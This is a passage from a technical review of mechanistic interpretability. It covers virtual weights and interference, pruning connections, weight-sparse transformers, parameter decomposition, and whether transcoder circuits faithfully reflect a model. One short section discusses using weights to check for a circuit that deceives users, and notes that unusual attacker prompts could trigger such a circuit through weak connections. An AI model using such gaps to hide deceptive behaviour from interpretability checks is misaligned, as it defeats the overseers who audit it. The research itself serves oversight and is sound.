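if that token is the correct one, and by the logarithm alone if it is not. With w and s equal to 1 and p equal to 0.3, the change is 0.79 for a correct token and −0.21 for a wrong one. If p stays the same, the weight is helpful on average only if its token is correct more than 21 per cent of the time. The token "utions" is never correct after "IN", so its weight must be harmful.

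Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating a weight's average effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes too much compute to calculate for every weight, so they mostly estimated it for samples of weights, over a billion tokens each.

Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list, because its connection was about a thousand times less effective than the leading ones. The leading tokens were now all plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

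A weight's size alone is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the order.

In other cases, sorting by effectiveness only partly solves the problem. The largest weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down, but some harmful weights remained near the top among the helpful ones. Effectiveness ignores whether an effect is good or bad, so the most harmful connections also rank high.

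A sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups in the table showed a similar pattern. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training therefore seems to correct the most consequential connections and leave many small errors elsewhere.

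### How many connections can be removed

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text from the same collection. Removing 45 per cent of them barely changed the loss. Removing 70 per cent raised it by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.99. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 nats, equivalent to multiplying that probability by 0.93. At every level, removing the least effective weights first did less damage than removing the smallest first.

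Even so, 15 per cent of 331 million is about 50 million connections, and the original one-layer model has only 2.9 million parameters. Keeping just 1 per cent of the connections, roughly as many as the model has parameters, made it perform much worse.

A better ranking might leave fewer connections to read. To find out how many fewer, Turner and colleagues estimated how helpful 7,765 randomly chosen weights were. On average, 47.6 per cent were helpful and 12.7 per cent did nothing. Many of the estimates were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but even counting only the clear cases, tens of per cent were helpful. A filter that kept every helpful weight would therefore leave tens of millions of weights.

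However, most of those weights help very little. In the sample, the top 2.43 per cent of weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness of all the helpful weights, and the top 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. In the whole model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. The 90 per cent figure is the most encouraging result in the study, though 8 million is still nearly three times the number of original parameters.

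These estimates assume that the effects of removing many weights add up, an assumption that Arora and colleagues criticise. The sample may also contain too few of the rare, extremely helpful weights to measure their share accurately. Finding the top 2.43 per cent would require calculating the helpfulness of every weight, which took too much computation even for this model.

### Why the choice of units may matter more

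Since so many weights are at least slightly helpful, Turner and colleagues suspect that no other ranking will do much better than ranking by effectiveness. They think the larger problem is the choice of units. A description of the same network can need many connections in one set of units and few in another.

They suggest that the model may sort tokens by properties such as language or part of speech. For example, tokens that end words could lead to tokens that begin new words. Suppose there are 2,000 tokens of the first kind and 1,500 of the second. Describing this rule token by token takes 3 million connections, all of which may be helpful. Adding a unit for "a new word comes next" reduces the number to 3,500, with one connection from each word-ending token to the unit and one from the unit to each word-beginning token. Removing interference can't produce this shorter description, because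 the 3 million connections are not interference.

The units in the study were also imperfect. Some transcoder features responded to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues did not break the four attention heads into smaller units, and each head probably had several functions.

Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not find a set of units in which the model becomes sparse. Arora and colleagues found that a learned ranking clearly beat ERA and TWERA on the toy circuit, which is some reason to think a better ranking could still help. But that circuit had only about 200 real connections, and nobody knows whether the language model has a comparably short description in any units.

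### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

If interference weights are just noise, removing them from a global description should make it clearer without losing anything important. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than real weights. They reason that interference weights do not help the model achieve what training rewards, and that most of the interference would disappear if the virtual weights could be trained directly. But they are not fully convinced of the claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. They add that whether global analysis is possible at all may depend on whether it is true.

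The main reason for doubt is that interference weights still affect the model. They may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose a feature receives a virtual weight of 0.05 from each of 1,000 unrelated features. On ordinary inputs, few of them are active, and a negative bias removes the false signal. An attacker who activates all 1,000 by 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the feature's input, as much as a genuine signal might.

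Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this link in toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip when features lay in opposite pairs. In the other direction, adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition.

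Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, attributes the reduction in superposition to the network dropping features that are easy to disrupt. When 30 features had strong signals and 70 had weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The result may not apply widely, because the strong signals were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the experiments covered only sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

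Stevinson and colleagues found more direct evidence that attacks exploit overlapping weights. Their test used the last layer of a classifier, which has one weight vector w for each class. If an attack turns class s into class t, the overlap predicts that the score of any other class c will change in proportion to

w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This prediction needs only the weights. For example, one attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When ten classes had to share two dimensions, the predicted and actual changes had an average correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In a synthetic task, networks with enough dimensions to keep every class separate resisted all 1,000 attacks.

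Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. The correlations were strongest in classifiers they had restricted to very few dimensions, but heavy weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produced correlations almost as high without a bottleneck.

The evidence from more realistic networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately. They interpret this as a sign that those versions have less superposition. They could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to test whether its vulnerability changed, and they acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. None of these experiments used a language model.

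Safety researchers may be able to ignore interference when checking whether training has built a circuit for deceiving users. But they need to account for it to find every input that could activate such a circuit, because an unusual prompt might activate the circuit through connections that were not useful during training.

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, so they do not settle this second question. Turner and colleagues also tested their pruned model only on text like its training data. A connection that has almost no effect on such text, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", could matter on a prompt that suppresses the paths that normally outweigh it. A description without that connection would be simpler and would predict the model's behaviour on most text, but it could be wrong about the prompts an attacker would choose.

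## Finding or training a form in which weights can be read

Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of units, which a better ranking of connections would not fix. Some researchers have therefore trained models, or replacements for parts of models, that have few connections. Others have looked for new units in the weights of existing models. These approaches differ in how much of the original model they preserve.

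### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the fraction of nonzero entries, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

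A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels. Rotating the stream would also make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the stream has a preferred set of axes, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. They used an optimiser to select which neurons and channels to keep, and froze the others at their average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as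 many connections as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task.

The quotation circuit has 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's signal as a key and the type signal as a value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

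For a global description, it matters how many other connections these units have. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without task data. They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts brackets. Its six channels have 283 connections, and units left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

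The bracket circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head attends almost equally to all the tokens so far, which averages a signal for opening brackets. A later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. But two opening brackets among 20 tokens have the same average as one among 10, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a code comment before the list caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These failures are strong evidence for the circuit because the researchers predicted them from its structure, on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

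Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed gives both smaller circuits and a more capable model, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the model interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

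A sparse model trained from scratch is also a different model from the one a safety researcher wants to understand. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model.

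### Explaining one weight at a time

In a readable model, one might hope to explain each surviving weight separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on four models: the Python model of Gao and colleagues; a sparse model and a dense model that Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained on short stories; and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

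They removed one MLP weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each of which tried to describe those places in the text. For example, one function was true wherever the token was "import" or "from". Each function had to meet two criteria:

- Recovery is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns when the weight is restored only where the function is true. It had to be at least 0.75.
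- Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is restored only where the function is false. It had to be at most 0.25.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it only on tokens where the function is true reduces this increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only on the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the function passes this test. To exclude vague descriptions, the function also had to be false for at least half of all tokens.

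The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a successful description. The test in the last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average score over ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
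| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent, which does not match the strictest test. The percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the four models stayed in the same order. The advantage of sparse models is therefore better established than any particular percentage.

Even in the sparse Python model, 85 per cent of the surviving weights failed the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that a short function cannot express. One weight in the quotation circuit had a score (the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse) of −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight. Marin-Llobet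 and Heimersheim acknowledge that a successful description specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### Readable circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' circuit experiments on three tasks in English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun to match a name and for a simplified IOI task. The advantage was less consistent for predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not show how the original model worked.

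In one test, the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsense task it had no reason to learn. The search still assembled a circuit that was over 95 per cent accurate. It had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

Circuits for the real tasks were also misleading. One head in the original model attended strongly to the name when predicting a pronoun, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token and succeeded only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Some units had different meanings before and after the search. One was active on questions in the circuit, but its activity in the full model did not distinguish questions from other sentences.

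In the simplified IOI task, the model must choose a pronoun that matches the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. He then tested the circuits on prompts where both names had the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these prompts, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed the first test gave it a probability near zero. Someone reading one of these failing circuits would expect the model to fail on same-gender prompts, although it usually succeeds on them.

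Drori attributes these problems to the search, not to sparse training. He set removed units to zero instead of to their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. He thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. The results are a reason to doubt circuits checked only by size and task loss, but less of a reason to doubt the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors in the full model.

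In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a cause. If a search can remove any set of units from a large network, it can choose units whose effects cancel in the way needed to produce the right answer. The proposed remedy is to remove many different combinations of the supposedly unimportant units, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible.

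### Limiting connections between transcoder features

One can also keep the original model and train a sparsely connected replacement for it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier features. This approach targets interference while the features are being learned, whereas ERA and TWERA filter the connections afterwards.

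Training gives every virtual weight a score between 0 and 1 and removes connections that score 0.5 or lower. A penalty lowers the scores, so a connection is kept only if it helps enough with reconstruction. The same connections are kept for every input, so the result is a global map. It can include the inhibitory connections that ERA and TWERA can miss.

Each training step runs the transcoders twice. The ordinary run uses the original model's activations as inputs, which keeps every layer close to the computation it replaces. The sparse run computes each feature from the earlier features still connected to it. Additional sparse autoencoders replace the attention layers' outputs, but the sparse run takes the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, so the map does not explain why a head attends where it does.

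In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, permitting more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the error remained high even with every connection in place because errors in one layer carried over into the next. Many features also stopped responding to any text, partly because of the general training set-up. With a median of about 100 connections per working feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, but reading them had no clear advantage over reading the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders.

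Sparse connections also do not ensure good features. A later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals, but it would need only one connection from a single "animal" feature.

### Dividing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition divides a model's own weights into parts, whereas transcoders learn new functions that imitate the model's layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three objectives for the parts: they should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

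Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a more practical version that tests parts by removing random combinations of them. A third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe it as follows:

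1. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a small remainder. Each part reads along one direction and writes along one direction, as in a singular value decomposition. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition.
2. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it).
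3. VPD wholly or partly removes the unimportant parts and checks that the predictions stay nearly the same. It picks some combinations at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. Penalties keep the number of important parts per token low and discourage any one part from being important too often.

The third step addresses the cancellation problem. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for small circuits could discard them. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

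This requirement should also let explanations of single prompts combine into a global one. If parts A and B are enough for one prompt, and B and C for another, then A, B and C together should still give the right output for both. Without the requirement, one could invent a separate part for every prompt that reproduces only that prompt's output. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works.

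### Results and limits of parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the parts and no remainder, the loss was 2.72. With only the parts that had nonzero importance at each token, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Keeping only those parts therefore loses a good deal of what the model learned.

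Most parts of attention matrices span several heads, unlike the units in methods that study one head at a time. For example, one query part that is active on certain linking verbs works with a key part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. A map with whole heads as its units would not show how these parts divide the work.

The researchers tested their interpretation of one part, which was active on emoticons, by editing it so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen this example because few parts seemed to be involved.

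The decomposition did not withstand a search for damaging removals. After 20 search steps, removing supposedly unimportant parts changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so the predictions were very different from the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such searches may be undesirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference in parts that normally do nothing. They don't know how much resistance is needed before explanations of single prompts can be safely combined.

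This makes *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post announcing the work, seem optimistic in describing the approach as "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models people care about. A commenter on the post also concedes that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them.

### Whether shared weights add up

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights are a sum of the mechanisms' separate contributions. This might be false when mechanisms share weights. In the earlier doubling example, two opposite features share a single weight, so the parts can add up correctly only if one part covers both features.

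Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing. Some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative along the direction they read. VPD's penalty on frequent use favors splitting parts with several functions, but it cannot help when no split both adds up to the original weights and gives each function what it needs, as in the doubling example.

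Even if the parts' weights add up to the network's weights, the parts' effects may not add. Suppose two parts send 3 and −2 to the same ReLU neuron. Together they give an output of 1, but separately they give 3 and 0, so explaining each part by itself would not explain the pair. A preliminary analysis suggested that the parts interact more simply than they could in the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence far from definitive. Their attribution graphs record how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them.

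The method also does not remove interference. Parts in different layers still interact through the residual stream, so one can compute virtual weights between them. Turner and colleagues expect these weights to contain the same kinds of misleading connections as the virtual weights between features.

### Splitting each matrix into sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The columns of A correspond to new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if each of four inputs connects to each of four outputs with a weight of 1, W has 16 connections, but routing them through one unit takes only eight. A unit for "a new word comes next" would save connections in the same way in the one-layer model.

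A and B can have only a limited number of nonzero entries, so the product is usually an approximation. Yan and colleagues choose the entries to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a vector of activations from a sample of text. This concentrates accuracy on the directions that the model uses. If activations are typically 100 times as large along one axis as along another, the same error in the weights costs 10,000 times as much there. Another version of the method minimises ‖W − AB‖² and needs no text at all.

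The table compares how much of an existing model each approach keeps.

| Approach | What it keeps of an existing model | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Nothing, though bridges can link the new model to an existing one | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Attention patterns and normalisation scales | Pythia-70M |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | All the weights, if one includes the remainder | 67 million parameters |
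| Sparse weight decomposition | An approximation of each matrix it replaces, and the rest of the model | All 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, or one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B |

In the single-matrix tests, Yan and colleagues matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained replacements with less than 1 per cent of the data. Their circuits also needed fewer connections to preserve or disrupt behaviour on tasks such as IOI. They compared their method with a modified version of VPD because the original did not reproduce the model's predictions accurately enough. To replace all the matrices in GPT-2 small, they had to fine-tune the nonzero values on text, which moves the result further from the original weights.

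The tests on Qwen3.5-27B show that the factorisation works on a matrix from a large model, but they don't provide a map of that model. A matrix has many possible factorisations, so matching its output doesn't show that the model's computation is organised around the new units. The sparse connections lead to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning in an ordinary transformer. A unit that connects to only a few of them may still be hard to interpret.

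New units may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary models form as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. However, the circuits come from gradients on particular tasks, so they do not show that the connections between neurons are sparse enough to read for every input.

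## What a strong connection proves about a mechanism

Even in well-chosen units, a weight describes only what one part of a network can do to another. Studies of weights often go further, from "A and B have a strong connection" to "the model uses A to inform B". This inference holds only under five conditions:

1. The score reflects the function that the network computes and does not depend on how its parameters happen to express that function.
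2. Real inputs send a signal along the path.
3. Normalisation, attention and the MLP layers between A and B let the signal through.
4. No other path cancels it.
5. A and B are parts of the model itself and not of a replacement that imitates it.

### Scores and parameters

Stretching the axes of the residual stream can change a composition score without changing the signal. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that MLP weights can be rescaled in a similar way. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's bias and all its input weights by 10, and divide its output weights by 10, the network computes the same function. But an input weight of 0.5 becomes 5, which could move the connection from the middle of a ranking to the top.

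The order of the inputs to a single neuron stays the same, so comparing those inputs is safer than comparing connections across a whole network. The effect of removing a connection also stays the same, which is an advantage of measures such as effectiveness.

### Paths without a signal

Large weights often join features that are never active together. In 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that this was true of a significant proportion of even the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Some of these features might have been active together in a larger sample of text, so the finding suggests interference but does not prove it.

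A signal on the path also does not prove a mechanism. The connection from "IN" to "utions" carries a signal whenever "IN" occurs, but it never improves the prediction.

### What lies between A and B

Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, which in many models grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in 18L, and they cite Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that the stream grows so that later layers can drown out old information with larger vectors, without having to delete it. If the stream grew by 10 per cent per layer, a vector from an early layer would count for only about a tenth as much 24 layers later. A virtual weight of 1 into a late unit may therefore contribute less than a weight of 0.5 into an early one, although the ranking of inputs to any single unit stays the same.

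If the path runs through an attention head, one also has to explain why the head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the attribution graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" promoted the answer "B". The connection was real but did not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments pointed to three features that seem to mark correct answers, but the researchers could only guess how these features direct attention.

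A direct path from A to B skips the MLP layers between them, but those layers still read A's output and can change what B receives. Suppose A adds 3 to the residual stream along some direction, and a neuron then removes any amount above 2. If the stream held nothing in that direction before A, B receives 2 because of A. If the stream already held 2, B receives 2 with or without A. The virtual weight from A to B is the same in both cases.

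### Two routes that cancel

Cancellation can mislead even when the weights describe every path exactly, as they do in the one-layer model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. One of that model's transcoder features is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in code that lists one declaration after another. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is.

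This feature receives information about position directly from the current position and also through the attention heads, which bring in the positions of the tokens they attend to. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts and found that when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 1 (the fitted line had a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912). Even at its largest, the sum of the two inputs was only about 30 per cent of the input required to activate the feature. Position could still determine whether the feature activates in a borderline case, but it does not explain the feature's behaviour.

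The tokens themselves explain much more. Newlines and other whitespace tokens both attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and this attention gives the feature similar input in both cases. But the direct weights are weakly positive for newlines and strongly negative for other whitespace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature needs an input of 10 and attention supplies 12. The feature is then active on a newline, which adds 0.5, but not on a tab, which subtracts 6.

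The feature responds to newlines, but someone who ranked the inputs by size would have put position first and overlooked the newline token. Ranking them by effectiveness put the newline and whitespace tokens at the top.

### Connections that belong to a replacement

A connection between two transcoder features is a fact about the transcoder. It is also a fact about the original model only if the two compute their outputs in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in 18L with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes easy cases.)

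To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding back whatever its features fail to reproduce and copying the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models share a mechanism. For a disguised malware request that the model refused, nearly all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were corrections, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

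Better evidence comes from changing the model and checking whether the graph predicts the effects. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The average Spearman rank correlation between these effects and the influence in the graph was 0.72. The graphs therefore rank influences fairly well, but the comparison ignored signs, so it does not test whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from suppression.

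Part of this agreement is also automatic, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the attention patterns stay fixed and feature A changes, the direct input to feature B must change by nearly the amount the graph implies, because the experiment repeats the same multiplication. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, the effect on B is almost guaranteed, so only the effect on C tests the graph.

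They also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the results was about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees). The errors compounded over further layers, where the directions drifted apart gradually but the sizes could become completely wrong. A chain of two or three connections in such a graph is therefore more credible than a long one.

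### How a transcoder can invent a connection

Olah built a simple case in which the true mechanism is known. He trained a transcoder to imitate a model that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately, using two ReLU neurons per entry: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The transcoder learned this solution almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input vector, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognised this vector and produced the whole output in one step.

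The new feature reduces the sparsity penalty, because the repeated input now activates one feature instead of three. But it also connects the first input to the second and third outputs, which are independent of it in the original model. Suppose the feature adds up the three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs, and no other feature is active. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (1.1, 1, 1), it gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) instead of (1.1, 1, 1).

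Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to match how the original outputs respond to small changes in the input. The invented feature disappeared, though some others remained slightly distorted. Olah calls these results very preliminary and warns that an exact match may be undesirable in real models, because superposition blurs these responses.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

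*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for leaving out intermediate steps. Its example is a hand-built network with four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Nothing passes from the transcoder's first-layer features to its second-layer features, even though cutting the link between the layers in the real network breaks the computation.

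The sparsity penalty causes this because it increases less when an already active feature writes to another layer than when a separate feature does. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses its length. A feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 therefore counts as 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would count as 4.

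Evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, which was not true of ordinary transcoders. When Gemma-2-2B completed a memorised software licence, ordinary transcoders suggested that the model relies mostly on general grammar circuits, but a cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows which account is right. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example from their own work. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn, but the cross-layer version does not show this.

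One objection is that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The experiment did not test the hand-built network on values between the two binary ones, though this would have been easy. Another objection is that the missing step would matter little if a one-step circuit gave the right output for every input. The usual answer is that two programs can multiply numbers correctly by different methods, and researchers use transcoders to find out which method the model uses.

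This answer is convincing for the claim that A informs B. The one-step circuit gives the right output on all 16 inputs, but it wrongly predicts that cutting the link between the layers will do nothing. It is still unclear how often real transcoders make this mistake. The proposed remedy is to penalize each decoder vector separately, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this hardly changed how active features were distributed over the layers.

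### A test on a known mechanism

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested a cross-layer transcoder on the year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues also used. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then varied the starting year to see how the most influential features responded.

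The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but several of the features did not implement the known rule. The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711, and a third promoted small numbers. These features might suggest that the model relies on a collection of special cases.

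That conclusion would be premature, since Goodfire selected all the features from one prompt. Selecting them from many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. For some features, the texts that activated them most strongly also suggested a more general greater-than rule than their measured effects on the output did. Goodfire could not explain this discrepancy.

### What a weak connection leaves open

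A weak connection is also unreliable evidence that two components don't communicate. A virtual weight covers only the direct path between them. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads influence name movers through the S-inhibition heads, so the mechanism would work even if their direct connection to name movers were zero. Known direct connections can also score poorly, as several in this circuit did under the projection kernel.

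A signal can also be spread over many heads. If 20 heads each add 0.05 to B's input, together they add 1, but each ranks below a single head that adds 0.1. A ranking of individual heads could miss most of such a group, including the heads that Kamath and colleagues had to change together in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

Normalisation can let A influence B even when the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and normalisation divides it by its length. B reads only the first coordinate and A writes only to the third, so the virtual weight is zero. Before A writes, B receives 3/5, or 0.6. If A adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length rises from 5 to 13, and B receives 3/13, or about 0.23.

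### What the weights establish alone

For given attention patterns and normalisation scales, the product of the matrices along a linear path gives the exact change in B's input for each unit that A writes. This holds for every input, tested or not. Weights can also rule out some mechanisms, such as a single attention head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without also promoting "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Weights can only suggest hypotheses about whether the signal occurs, what it means and whether it affects the output, and these need to be tested by experiment.

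### What ablation adds

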